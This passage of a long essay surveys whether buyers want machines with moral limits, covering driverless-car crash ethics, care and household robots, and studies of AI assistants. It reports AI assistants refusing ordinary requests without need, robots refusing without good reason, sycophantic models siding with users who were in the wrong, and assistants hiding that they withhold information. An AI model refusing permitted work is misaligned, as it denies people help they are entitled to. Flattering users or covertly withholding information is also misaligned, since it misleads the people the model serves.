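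The argument depends on the switch being voluntary. If a government also banned human driving, or if most people came to use driverless taxis, far fewer people would keep driving because they disliked the law. The surveys also cannot show whether the law would put off 1 driver in 450 or 1 in 4, because they measured how people felt about a car that none of them could buy.

### Mercedes-Benz's answer

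At the Paris motor show in autumn 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance and safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, told journalists that the company's future self-driving cars would save the people inside. According to *Save the driver, says Benz* (Taylor, 2016), he argued that crashes are complicated, and that if a car sacrificed its passengers, nobody could be sure what would happen to the people it had spared. He said the car should therefore save "the ones you know you can save".

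Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, noted that this policy would seemingly make the cars more attractive to buyers. But Mercedes-Benz told Morris that von Hugo had been misquoted, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. Its parent company, Daimler, said in a statement printed in full in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* that it had never decided in favour of occupants, and that German law did not permit it to choose one person over another.

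Von Hugo's fuller remarks make his position more thoughtful but do not reverse it. Jalopnik thought the company couldn't win, because one answer made it look monstrous and the other meant telling customers that their car might kill them. If the company had cared only about buyers' wish for self-protection, it would have had no reason to retreat. Still, it lost no sales by retreating, since it had no such car to sell, and a buyer could not have checked what the car would really do.

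### Later surveys

*Causes of Social Dilemma* (Morita and Managi, 2019) is the most direct repeat of the third study. It used a similar scenario with a far larger sample, collecting 14,829 usable answers from all over Japan. Respondents again thought the sacrifice more moral than not, with an average rating of 59.4 out of 100, and again leaned towards buying the self-protective car, but only slightly. Average purchase intention was 41.9 for the self-protective car and 38.8 for the minimising one. Of the respondents, 36.7% preferred the self-protective car, 32.3% preferred the minimising one, and the rest rated them equally.

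Morita and Managi conclude that the social dilemma will arise in Japan too, but their figures show that many respondents' buying intentions matched their moral views. Of those who leaned towards the sacrifice and preferred one car to the other, 3,952 preferred the minimising car and 2,489 the self-protective one. Only about one in six of the whole sample approved of the sacrifice but preferred a car that would not make it, though that is enough to matter to a carmaker.

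They also found a wider gap among people who expected self-driving cars to reduce accidents. These people thought the sacrifice more moral than sceptics did, but leaned further towards the self-protective car. One explanation they offer is that these people trusted a minimising car to work exactly as designed, and so to sacrifice them. If this is right, carmakers will not overcome buyers' reluctance just by proving that the cars are safe.

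The findings of Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, differed even more from the 2016 results. They asked 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan to choose between a car that would save the most people, one that would save its occupants and one that would save pedestrians. In Britain, 45.7% wanted to buy the car that saves the most people, and 23.4% the one that saves its occupants. In Japan, 56.9% wanted the car that saves pedestrians, and 15.6% the one that saves its occupants. In both countries, the most popular purchase was also the car that most respondents thought everyone should have.

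The answers changed sharply when the researchers mentioned family. If a young relative would often be a passenger, 57% of the British respondents chose the car that saves its occupants. If the relative would often be a pedestrian, 50% chose the car that saves pedestrians.

That second answer is odd as a buying choice, because the cars most likely to hit a child on the pavement belong to other people. In the table, Ann cannot protect her household from Ben's car by buying a minimising car herself. The respondents seem to have been saying what sort of car they wanted on the roads, which is closer to voting than to shopping. People similarly vote for more humane egg production than they pay for when they shop.

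In a commentary on the 2016 studies, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017) object that Bonnefon and colleagues showed respondents only the passenger's side, so some may have forgotten that car buyers are pedestrians too. A reminder can clearly change what people say. But Ann already knows that she walks down her street, and she still does better with the self-protective car, so reminding her gives her a reason to support a law but not to buy a different car.

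People who consider a crash from the passenger's viewpoint do not always favour the passenger. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which most people chose to sacrifice the passenger even from that viewpoint. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) placed people in simulated dilemmas and found them surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. However, the simulations did not put participants' lives at risk, and neither study asked people to buy a car.

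The 2016 respondents were less selfish when they imagined themselves alone in the car, and in the third study they slightly preferred to buy the minimising car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points this out and adds that most real cars carry only the driver. But a parent who drives to work alone may also use the car to take the children to school, and will probably think of them when choosing it. The fourth study also found a gap between approval and willingness to buy, without mentioning any relatives.

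Takaguchi and colleagues confirmed that people dislike a mandate, but cast doubt on the idea that they mainly fear being killed by their own car. On a scale from 1 to 7, British respondents' average likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 5.13 at the start. It fell to 4.14 if all cars had to save the most people, and to 4.13 if all cars had to save their occupants. If that fear were the main reason, the second rule should have reassured them.

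The respondents may have objected to losing the choice, and the researchers suggest letting each buyer choose a setting. But when the respondents answered the first question, they had read only that someone would have to program the cars in advance for collisions, and not yet whom the cars might save. Reading about those options may have put them off, and if so, a choice of settings would too.

### What the choice is worth

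Most of these surveys did not make the respondents give anything up. Takaguchi and colleagues came closer by offering pairs of imaginary cars at prices from £15,000 to £23,000. On average, the British respondents would have needed a discount of about £3,170 to accept the car that saves its occupants instead of the one that saves the most people. The Japanese would have needed about £6,470, and would have paid about £4,180 extra for the car that saves pedestrians. Still, 65 of the 186 British respondents preferred the car that saves its occupants to the one that saves the most people, so a company selling only the latter would disappoint many buyers. The researchers also cite a survey of 580 people in China that found the opposite, with respondents on average willing to pay more for the car that saves its occupants.

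These sums are too large for the risk involved. If Ann would pay £5 to remove a one in a million chance of dying, the self-protective setting in the invented case is worth only £5 to her. Nobody would choose a £15,000 car for a £5 benefit. The British respondents either thought such crashes were common or named large sums to express a principle, since they did not have to pay.

Von Hugo thought such crashes would be much less common than people believed, and said that 99% of his engineers' work went into preventing them. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that the crashes may be very rare, but think they are so emotionally striking that they will affect decisions anyway. A single film of a car killing its owner could certainly cost a company more than £5 per customer. Without such a scandal, buyers' preferences would barely affect the company's sales, and it would have more reason to follow liability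 law.

Yoo, Kumagai and colleagues, in *Willingness to Buy and/or Pay Disparity*, surveyed more than 180,000 people in Japan and found that those willing to buy a fully automated car were not always willing to pay for one. Morita and Managi (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, estimated that Japanese consumers would not pay enough for automated driving for it to gain a meaningful share of the car market. Many of them would decide on price before they considered the crash setting.

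### What buyers and passengers choose in practice

No carmaker or taxi operator appears to have let its customers choose between saving themselves and saving pedestrians in 2025 or 2026. In a driverless taxi, the passenger chooses the destination and the fleet operator decides how the car drives. Researchers therefore can't compare survey answers with the choices customers actually make.

German car buyers may never get to choose whether their car puts its occupants or pedestrians first. Christoph Lütge, a member of the government's ethics commission on automated driving, discusses its guidelines in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* under the heading "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". According to Takaguchi and colleagues, the commission said that cars should not sacrifice pedestrians to save their occupants. Germany passed an Act on Autonomous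 Driving in 2021, but *How to regulate moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars* describes the act's treatment of crashes that force this choice as "(non-)regulation".

The choices cars now make between passengers and pedestrians are much less dramatic. In *Riding Along with Mercedes and its in-city driver assistance system*, Baldwin (2026) describes riding through San Francisco in an electric Mercedes with the same von Hugo. When a pedestrian looked about to step into the road, the car moved over slightly. Mercedes calls the system a co-driver and does not claim the car drives itself.

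A car that moves over to give a pedestrian more room makes the pedestrian a little safer, but on a narrow street it may bring its passengers a little closer to oncoming traffic. Over millions of journeys, small adjustments like this could affect more lives than the rare crashes in which somebody must die. But buyers would struggle to notice these adjustments, let alone compare them between brands.

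Research on why people accept automated cars has mostly concerned matters other than ethics. Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries about cars that drive themselves in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Drivers were more likely to intend to use such a car if they thought it would be useful (a standardised direct effect of 0.38), if they thought people important to them would approve (0.33), and if they expected to enjoy it (0.19). Ease of use (0.05) and having the necessary knowledge and support (0.03) mattered much less.

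The order of the three is less certain than it appears from the numbers. Saravanos acknowledges that the answers about usefulness, approval, enjoyment and intention overlapped so much that they may partly reflect one general liking for the idea. The data came from an earlier survey and recorded intentions, not purchases. Saravanos's model also included no question about whom the car should save, so it cannot show that buyers don't care about this.

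Morita and Managi report that Shariff and colleagues proposed in 2017 to sell minimising cars by appealing to buyers' wish to look virtuous. People in the fourth study wanted others to own such cars, so an owner might expect some admiration. But her neighbours can't see how her car would behave in a crash, so they would have to take her word for it.

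## Whether households want a robot with morals

Most car owners will never find out what their car would do in a fatal crash, but a household robot would have to decide several times a day whose wishes count, in front of the people concerned. Some of those decisions would benefit its buyer, so he might happily pay for part of the robot's morality but expect a lower price because of the rest.

### Whom the morals serve

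A domestic robot's moral behaviour can benefit its owner, other members of the household, or outsiders, including animals.

An owner benefits from a robot that tells him the truth, keeps his secrets and looks after him when he is frail. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot guide dog that refuses its blind owner's order to go when it isn't safe. The owner would pay extra for this refusal, since a guide dog that always obeyed would be no use to him. He probably wants honesty and privacy as well, but these are credence qualities, which buyers can't easily check even after the purchase, so a maker that profits from his data may be tempted to promise more than it delivers.

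The same paper describes a robot that refuses to fetch a beer because its owner is an alcoholic. The refusal is for his benefit, but he doesn't want to be refused when he is thirsty. He may have bought the robot for this purpose while sober, as people buy other devices to restrain themselves, or he may return it.

Buyers usually care about the other members of their household. One question in a Great Bend Tribune feature is what a robot should do if a child tells it to pour a hot drink on a younger sibling. Any decent parent would pay for a robot that refuses, and the refusal frustrates the child, not the buyer. Another question is whether a companion robot should report a child's confidences to the parents. Some parents would pay for one that does, against the child's wishes. A man who tells the robot to go through his wife's letters will be annoyed if it refuses, even though she lives there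 and may have paid half the price. A guest has even less influence, because she is only there for the evening and never sees the contract.

Outsiders include the neighbour with the pear tree. In the same paper, a robot taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn even if nobody is watching, and the outsiders in that case are other road users. The buyer benefits from these refusals only if he cares about the people they protect or about what those people think of him.

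Whose wishes the robot frustrates matters more than distance from the buyer. Buyers have good reason to pay for a robot that limits other people. The parent pays for one that disobeys the child, while the man with the letters resents one that disobeys him, even though both refusals protect someone in the family.

### A father who will not take his pills

All of this can come up when a care robot's user skips a single pill. Suppose a daughter buys the robot for her father, who lives alone and is of sound mind. He decides not to take his medicine, and she wants the robot to tell her whenever he skips it.

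In *Robot Be Good*, published in Scientific American, Susan and Michael Anderson describe giving a learning program cases in which people had already settled what was right. From these, the program derived the general principle that a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect his welfare. The Andersons then programmed this principle into NAO, a humanoid robot just under two feet tall, which can find the patient, bring him his medicine, remind him to take it and email an overseer, usually a doctor.

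The overseer first tells NAO when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could do, and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters how much good the medicine could do and how soon the patient would lose that benefit. NAO uses these figures to calculate how well it is meeting its duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. The results change as the hours pass. NAO issues a reminder once reminding is better than keeping quiet, and sends the email only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. AZoRobotics reports that NAO backs off if the drug is just a painkiller.

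The father would probably like this robot better than one that reported every missed pill. But whoever enters the numbers determines how long it waits before reporting one. In a simplified version, harm rises steadily after a missed dose, and the robot sends its email when harm reaches 2 points. If the doctor enters a maximum harm of 4 points after eight hours, the robot sends the email after four hours. If the daughter sets up the robot herself and enters 8 points instead, it sends the email after two. Her setting halves the time he has to change his mind in private, even though the robot follows the same ethical principle.

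She might still prefer the robot that respects her father's privacy. Suppose a robot that reports everything would be worth £3,000 to her if he kept it, but there is a 40% chance that he will shut it in the garage. It is then worth only £1,800 to her. If a robot that reports only dangerous lapses would be worth £2,400, and the chance that he shuts it away is 10%, it is worth £2,160. A constraint that protects the user against the buyer can therefore raise what the buyer will pay, provided that the user, unlike a bedridden father, can get rid of the robot.

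Suppose the father's pills are for epilepsy and he still drives. If he misses them, he endangers pedestrians, whom NAO's three duties don't cover. A robot that also had duties to the public might report him to the driving licence authority. He would then have to stop driving and his daughter would have to take him shopping, so both of them might pay to have this feature removed.

### Who should the care robot obey?

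People seem to think that paying for a care robot gives someone authority over it. The closest thing to a survey of buyers is a poll that the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, reported in *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015). The poll received 325 responses about two patients whose doctors had advised them to change their habits. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic, orders her robot to fetch her a drink. Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old man who has had a stroke, orders junk food.

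More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Almost half of those who said the patient's own robot should always obey switched to "never" when it belonged to someone else. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter. They may not have noticed how much it affected their own answers.

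One respondent proposed a robot that would refuse once or twice and then give in. That would suit a buyer who wants some discouragement but also the final say. However, nobody in the poll had to choose a robot or pay for one, and whether a robot should fetch whisky for Emma is a separate question from whether it should tell her daughter about it.

Other research suggests that people would object if the robot went further and forced the father to take his pills. For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes (average age 80) and found that autonomy and trust were central to their worries about robots. They then ran four experiments with 2,150 participants, who read about a doctor ordering a human or robot nurse to forcibly medicate an unwilling patient. Participants were more accepting of nurses who disobeyed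 and respected the patient's wishes than of those who followed the order, and they disapproved of forced medication more when the nurse was a robot. These judgements did not depend on whether the nurse seemed competent or whether the patient later died.

The participants were outsiders judging a nurse. A daughter who has just found three days' worth of heart pills in the bin could easily feel differently. Still, the results give makers little reason to think a care robot that obeys every order from the person in charge would be popular.

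### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

Animals cannot buy a robot or complain about one, so demand for a robot that protects them depends entirely on buyers' sympathy. An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner sucks up beetles along with the crumbs. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes a design for one that would spare ladybirds and other harmless or useful insects.

The robot follows a decision tree that checks whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal, and how big the animal is. A cat is too large for the robot to swallow, so only small animals are a problem. To recognise a ladybird, the robot looks for the right colour, measures the spots and compares the whole shape with images of the species. It needs all three tests because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. If it finds a ladybird, it stops and, if necessary, alerts the owner, who can carry the insect outside.

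Bendel argues that such a robot needs no universally accepted ethics because it "does what its owner would do too". The owner bought it for that purpose, and people who want to vacuum up spiders can buy or request a different version. He compares this with the market for fair trade and organic goods. The same sensors could also stop the robot from swallowing a ring or a banknote, so a buyer who doesn't care about beetles might still pay for them.

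This works because the owner never wanted to kill the ladybird. The vacuum cleaner would have killed it while he was out, and LADYBIRD lets him avoid harm he would regret. It doesn't protect insects in a house whose owner doesn't care about them, and a similar gardening robot wouldn't protect the pear tree if the man who wants the tree dead could choose another version of the robot.

In January 2017 Bendel's university in Switzerland advertised a student project to build a prototype. Neither LADYBIRD nor the Andersons' version of NAO appears to have become a household product. NAO itself was on sale for about $9,000, according to the Great Bend Tribune, but the Andersons added the ethical principle, which they programmed with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. They later extended its three duties to seven, including keeping commitments and staying ready for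 work.

The absence of ethical robots from the shops is weak evidence that households don't want them. Hardly anyone had a robot at home that could have used NAO's principle, and a daughter who only wanted to know about missed pills could use a much cheaper dispenser that sent her a message. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, found that robots described as ethical worked only in very limited settings. She thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence than to keep trying to supply it. A company might make the same decision for commercial reasons, because a robot with one moral skill is hard to sell to someone who wants the washing-up done.

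### How people take a refusal

If a company sold a robot that refused orders, customers might resent the tone of the refusal as much as the refusal itself. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested this with 58 Americans recruited online, who watched videos of a humanoid robot called Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint about how to win or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet.

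Pepper never agreed to the student's request. In some videos it asked him a question, such as whether he was sure he should be asking this, and in others it told him off and said the request was wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations and rated them on scales from 0 to 100.

Participants thought looking in the wallet was much worse than giving a hint. They found the rebuke far too harsh for the hint. There was weaker evidence that they found the question too gentle for the wallet. Pepper's average likeability rating fell after all four exchanges, but the drop was clear only when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint. Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of gentleness.

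This is somewhat encouraging for makers, because changing a few words costs almost nothing. But every version of Pepper resisted the request, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have liked an obedient Pepper more. The participants were also watching a robot they didn't own refuse an order they hadn't given, and the student who wanted the hint might have given Pepper a lower score.

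*Getting Robots to Say No*, a Scientific American interview with Gordon Briggs, describes an experiment he ran with Matthias Scheutz. A robot built a tower, and participants then told it to knock the tower down. One version obeyed without protest. The other pleaded that it had worked hard on the tower and asked them not to make it do this, but it obeyed in the end if they kept insisting. Such a robot has no ethical constraint in the strict sense, since the person can always get his way. This appeals to makers because they lose few customers who want obedience. But the robot would protect the pear tree only if the neighbour who wanted to kill it could be embarrassed into giving up.

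Owners may also tire of a robot that refuses too often. *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares several simulated robots over 100 episodes each. A robot that always obeyed had an unsafe rate of 70.2%. One that followed a simple rule and refused risky commands had a rate of 25.8%. It refused 10.6 times per episode, and 91% of those refusals were justified. A robot trained by trial and error had a rate of 0.5%, but it refused 19.2 times per episode, and only 78% of those refusals were justified. The safest robot therefore refused without good reason about four times per episode, compared with about once for the robot with the simple rule.

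The simulated users trusted the safest robot most, but a real owner might lose patience with a robot that wrongly refuses to clean the oven. The researchers also had 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine, read about robots that obeyed or refused unsafe commands. The participants rated the robots on measures such as trust, safety and blame, but not on whether they would want one at home.

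### When the rules bind somebody else

Consumers may like a moral machine more when it restrains a company than when it restrains them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of "moral compliance", which means applying moral rules that others have already settled. In the first four, participants read about a company that wanted to behave ethically but could make more money by cutting corners. Either an AI system or a human executive checked that the company followed the rules.

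The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale. Most are for willingness to buy the company's products, but the rating for the bank also covers whether the checking seemed appropriate.

| Product and number of participants | Human checks | AI checks |
|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes (259) | 4.53 | 4.88 |
| Milk (203 students) | 4.64 | 5.14 |
| T-shirts (193 students) | 4.48 | 4.86 |
| Banking (299) | 4.21 | 5.24 |
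| Athletic shoes, repeated (part of 601) | 4.53 | 4.85 |

The AI's advantage was small for goods and larger for the bank. Nyilasy and colleagues think it arises because people don't suspect an AI of ulterior motives. In the banking study, participants rated the human's ulterior motives at 4.36 and the AI's at 3.02.

Their attempt to confirm this explanation failed. In the fourth study, they told some participants that the checker had previously put profit before ethics. If people preferred the AI because it seemed to lack motives, this information should have removed its advantage. Willingness to buy fell sharply, to 3.49 with the AI and 3.19 with the human, but the gap between them hardly changed. The researchers argue that participants still suspected the human more, even after reading the same thing about both. That is possible, but people may also prefer the AI for some other reason,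 such as expecting it to check more thoroughly.

In the fifth study, 302 people rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results, on a scale from 0 for the human to 100 for the AI. When the job was to apply existing rules, the average rating was 46.9, slightly on the human's side but close enough to 50 that the difference could be chance. When the job was to decide what the rules should be, the average was 34.5. People were more willing to trust an AI to apply rules than to make moral judgements, but they did not clearly prefer it to a person for either task.

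In all five studies, the rules restricted the company. Shoppers could support an AI that stops a shoe company from using forced labour without giving anything up, and the scenarios did not ask them to pay a higher price. The researchers mention that people face restrictions themselves when a chatbot refuses a request, but they did not test how people feel about that.

In the father's case, the daughter could be in the shopper's position. If she employed a carer to give him his pills, she might well pay for a robot that checked whether the carer did so, because the carer, unlike the robot, has a reason to skip visits. She might be willing to pay less if the robot also recorded her shouting at her father. The studies provide much stronger evidence of demand for a robot that checks on a carer than for one that also records its owner's misconduct.

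### What makers of home humanoids promise

Households can now order a humanoid robot, so their purchases could in principle reveal their preferences. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied robot 5 feet 6 inches tall. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months, according to Merritt (2026) in Fortune. On its order page, *NEO*, 1X asked for a refundable $200 deposit and promised deliveries in the United States from 2026.

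NEO's main moral problem comes from its limited abilities. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, it did none of the tasks autonomously. 1X says NEO works on its own by default, but for a chore it doesn't know, the owner can schedule an "Expert", a 1X staff member who guides the robot remotely and sees through its cameras. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* notes that the Chinese maker Unitree has also told customers that most tasks will need remote operation while its robots learn.

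1X's promises mostly protect the owner from 1X. AiNews reports that the owner has to agree each time an expert connects, that lights on the robot's ears change colour during the session, and that the owner can end it at any moment. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes the company as saying that it does not sell the data from NEO's work or use it to build a profile of the owner, and that the owner can opt out of helping to improve the robot. TechRadar found plenty of people online who were still worried, and they have a point, because an owner cannot see what happens to the recordings.

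Owners can also keep NEO out of certain rooms, and 1X may be able to blur the people in its pictures, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Blurring would protect a guest or a teenage son as well as the buyer, but the buyer is the one who agrees to the session. 1X's chief executive describes privacy as a sliding scale: the more data owners give up, the better the robot works. Since owners who opt out would get worse housework, the number who do so, if 1X published it, would be better evidence of how much they value privacy than a survey.

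NEO refuses tasks more for safety than for ethical reasons. It won't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. That might stop a child from using it to scald a sibling, which buyers have good reason to welcome. But Merritt lists watering plants among its simple chores, and a robot that can water plants can probably pour weedkiller along a fence. None of these promises covers an order to harm someone outside the house.

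For now, the neighbour's best protection may be the human expert on 1X's staff. If the owner books a session because NEO doesn't know how to use weedkiller, the expert will see the fence and the tree and can decline to help. This protection will disappear as NEO learns to do more by itself, which is what customers are paying for. Nobody appears to have published a survey on whether people who ordered a home humanoid would want it to refuse.

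## What users of AI assistants choose

AI assistants provide the best evidence so far on whether people want machines with moral limits. Hundreds of millions of people use them, some run into the limits, and switching is easy and often free. A man who wants to kill his neighbour's pear tree cannot yet buy a robot that will reliably do it, but he can ask an assistant how to do it without her noticing. If it refuses, he can ask a rival assistant within a minute.

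The limits also differ between companies. Ao and Wu (2026) compare four of them in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. OpenAI and Anthropic each have some rules that customers can adjust and others that no customer can change. Google lets software developers choose how strictly its Gemini models filter hate speech or sexual content, but always blocks certain core harms. xAI gives more weight to user control, within legal and safety limits.

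Assistants also differ in price, speed and skill, so switching between them does not by itself show what a user thinks of the limits. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by studying one kind of behaviour at a time.

### Votes on refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a program to label the rest, and examined 49,938 comparisons in which the visitor made only one request.

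| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical warning, then an answer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical warning, then an answer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Visitors disliked technical refusals, such as a model explaining that it cannot look up today's gold price, but they disliked ethical refusals more. An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time when the other model gave an ordinary answer.

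Some of the ethical refusals were probably unnecessary. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects harmful content, did not flag 70% of the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds, including some involving light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of contests when the tool had flagged the request and 7% when it had not. They won 15% when the request was about illegal activity. Visitors were somewhat more forgiving when the model had a good reason to refuse, but they still usually preferred the other answer.

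An ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after controlling for which models were competing and how long their answers were. More than half of the penalty for an ethical refusal may therefore be for not answering, rather than for objecting on moral grounds.

Ethical refusals carried a penalty of 37 points, but models gave them in only 2.7% of their answers. At that rate, refusals would reduce a model's wins by about one in every 100 contests, or about 3 in 1,000 if it refused only the flagged requests. A company could easily lose more users than that by releasing a slightly less capable model.

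Pasch treats the votes as revealed preferences, but they are weaker evidence than purchases because voting is free. People also visit Chatbot Arena to test models, and some presumably make forbidden requests to see what happens.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether users accept a refusal more readily when they have bad intentions. They gave 480 people a motive for each request. A participant asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The participant then read and rated one of five kinds of answer, ranging from a flat refusal to full help.

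Across 3,840 ratings, the motive made almost no difference, and participants preferred full help even when they were pretending to be malicious. People who really want to offend somebody are unlikely to like a refusal any better.

Zheng and colleagues found that the way of withholding help users disliked least was what they call partial compliance, in which the assistant gives vague, general information and doesn't say it is holding anything back. This reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Most of the nine models they tested rarely did this, so companies could apparently make their limits less annoying at little cost.

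But partial compliance works partly by hiding that the assistant is withholding something, which raises an ethical problem of its own. A novelist who gets a vague answer about poisons may conclude that the assistant has no more information, whereas after a plain refusal she would at least have known to look elsewhere.

People were also more satisfied with made-up answers than with an admission that the assistant could not answer, according to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026). Adding an explanation to occasional admissions raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Although these were not moral refusals, a company that wants its assistant to admit ignorance similarly faces lower user satisfaction.

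### Whether refused users leave

A company cares more about whether refusals make people stop using its product than about whether they annoy people. This effect is hard to measure because people who make risky requests may be likely to leave anyway. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by relying on the fact that models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request from one person and grant the identical request from another.

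Kireyev compared many conversations that began with similar requests to see whether users sent another message after a model refused or answered. In one example, two people asked the model Vicuna-13b to write a violent speech for gangsters, and the person it refused left while the other continued the conversation. The conversations came from two large public collections and covered 15 models, and the comparison adjusted for the wording and riskiness of the requests.

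Kireyev had enough data for 13 groups of conversations, each between one model and one set of users. In seven groups, a refusal made the user 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to continue. There was no clear effect in the other six.

Comparing users who were refused with everyone else, without adjustments, would have exaggerated the harm from refusals. Users refused by a model called Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the adjustments reduced the gap to 3 points, small enough to be chance. The other 18 points reflected the kind of conversation in which the model refused.

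The effect of a refusal also shrank over successive versions of GPT-4. A refusal reduced the chance of another message by 17.4 percentage points in the March 2023 version, 13.4 in the November 2023 version and 9.8 in the January 2024 version. OpenAI may have learned to word refusals better, or its users may have become used to them. Kireyev's method can't separate these explanations.

The effect of a refusal depends on the users as well as the model. A refusal by GPT-4o led to a drop of 7.6 points in ordinary conversations but only 2.9 in a set chosen for risky requests. People who continue after a refusal are not necessarily content. Among one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the written replies to a refusal repeated the request or asked for something worse.

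Kireyev measured only whether users sent another message, not whether they came back the next day or cancelled a subscription. Many of them were enthusiasts trying out free research websites, who could leave without losing anything. Someone who pays for an assistant and uses it all day at work may put up with an occasional refusal.

### Flattery

An assistant with morals sometimes has to tell its user that he is in the wrong. If the man has already cut the roots of the pear tree and asks whether the neighbour is overreacting, an honest assistant would suggest that he apologise, while a sycophantic one, which flatters users or agrees with them too readily, would tell him that he had every right to dig.

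In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had decided in every case that the writer had behaved badly. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read an answer that either supported or criticised them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to either support or criticise them. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got the supportive version and those who got the critical one.

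| Rating | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How right the person felt | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

People also trusted the supportive version more, both as a competent adviser and as a moral one. In their comments, they called it fair and objective about as often as others said the same of the critical version. Impartiality is thus another credence quality, because a user who has heard only his own side of the quarrel can't easily tell whether the assistant has judged it fairly. The other person in the quarrel is a third party who may miss out on an apology because of a conversation she never hears about.

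These results may overstate the demand for flattery, because the critical version in the second experiment was severe. The researchers had told it to treat the participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No participant talked to an assistant that took the quarrel seriously, saw some merit on both sides and gently recommended an apology, so people may have preferred flattery to harsh criticism without preferring it to balanced advice. Participants also only said that they would come back, which does not show that they would have done so.

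Still, Cheng and colleagues are right to worry about incentives, because companies train assistants partly on what users like. If people give higher ratings to flattering answers, the training will produce more flattery even if nobody at the company wants it. *Moloch's Bargain* found that models trained to win over an audience similarly became more dishonest.

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the public criticised it as overly sycophantic. People can enjoy being told they are right and still be put off by ridiculous praise, so the complaints don't contradict the experiments. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people notice the flattery. If so, public criticism will discourage companies from obvious flattery but have less effect on flattery that users mistake for good judgement.

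### Cheating through a machine

Some users want an assistant to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest person would make 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would make 60.

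In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The machines took instructions in different ways:

| How people reported their rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

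People who report the rolls themselves have to tell each lie, while people using the dial can turn it towards profit and let the machine misreport the rolls. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating feel less wrong, because people can avoid admitting to themselves what they have asked for.

People took the opportunity to cheat comfortably once they had it, but in the second study they did not seek it out, at least not for an extra 25 cents. The 801 participants could report the rolls themselves or use a machine, and about half used the machine whichever kind they were offered. The researchers had expected more people to choose the machine when it let them cheat without explicitly asking it to.

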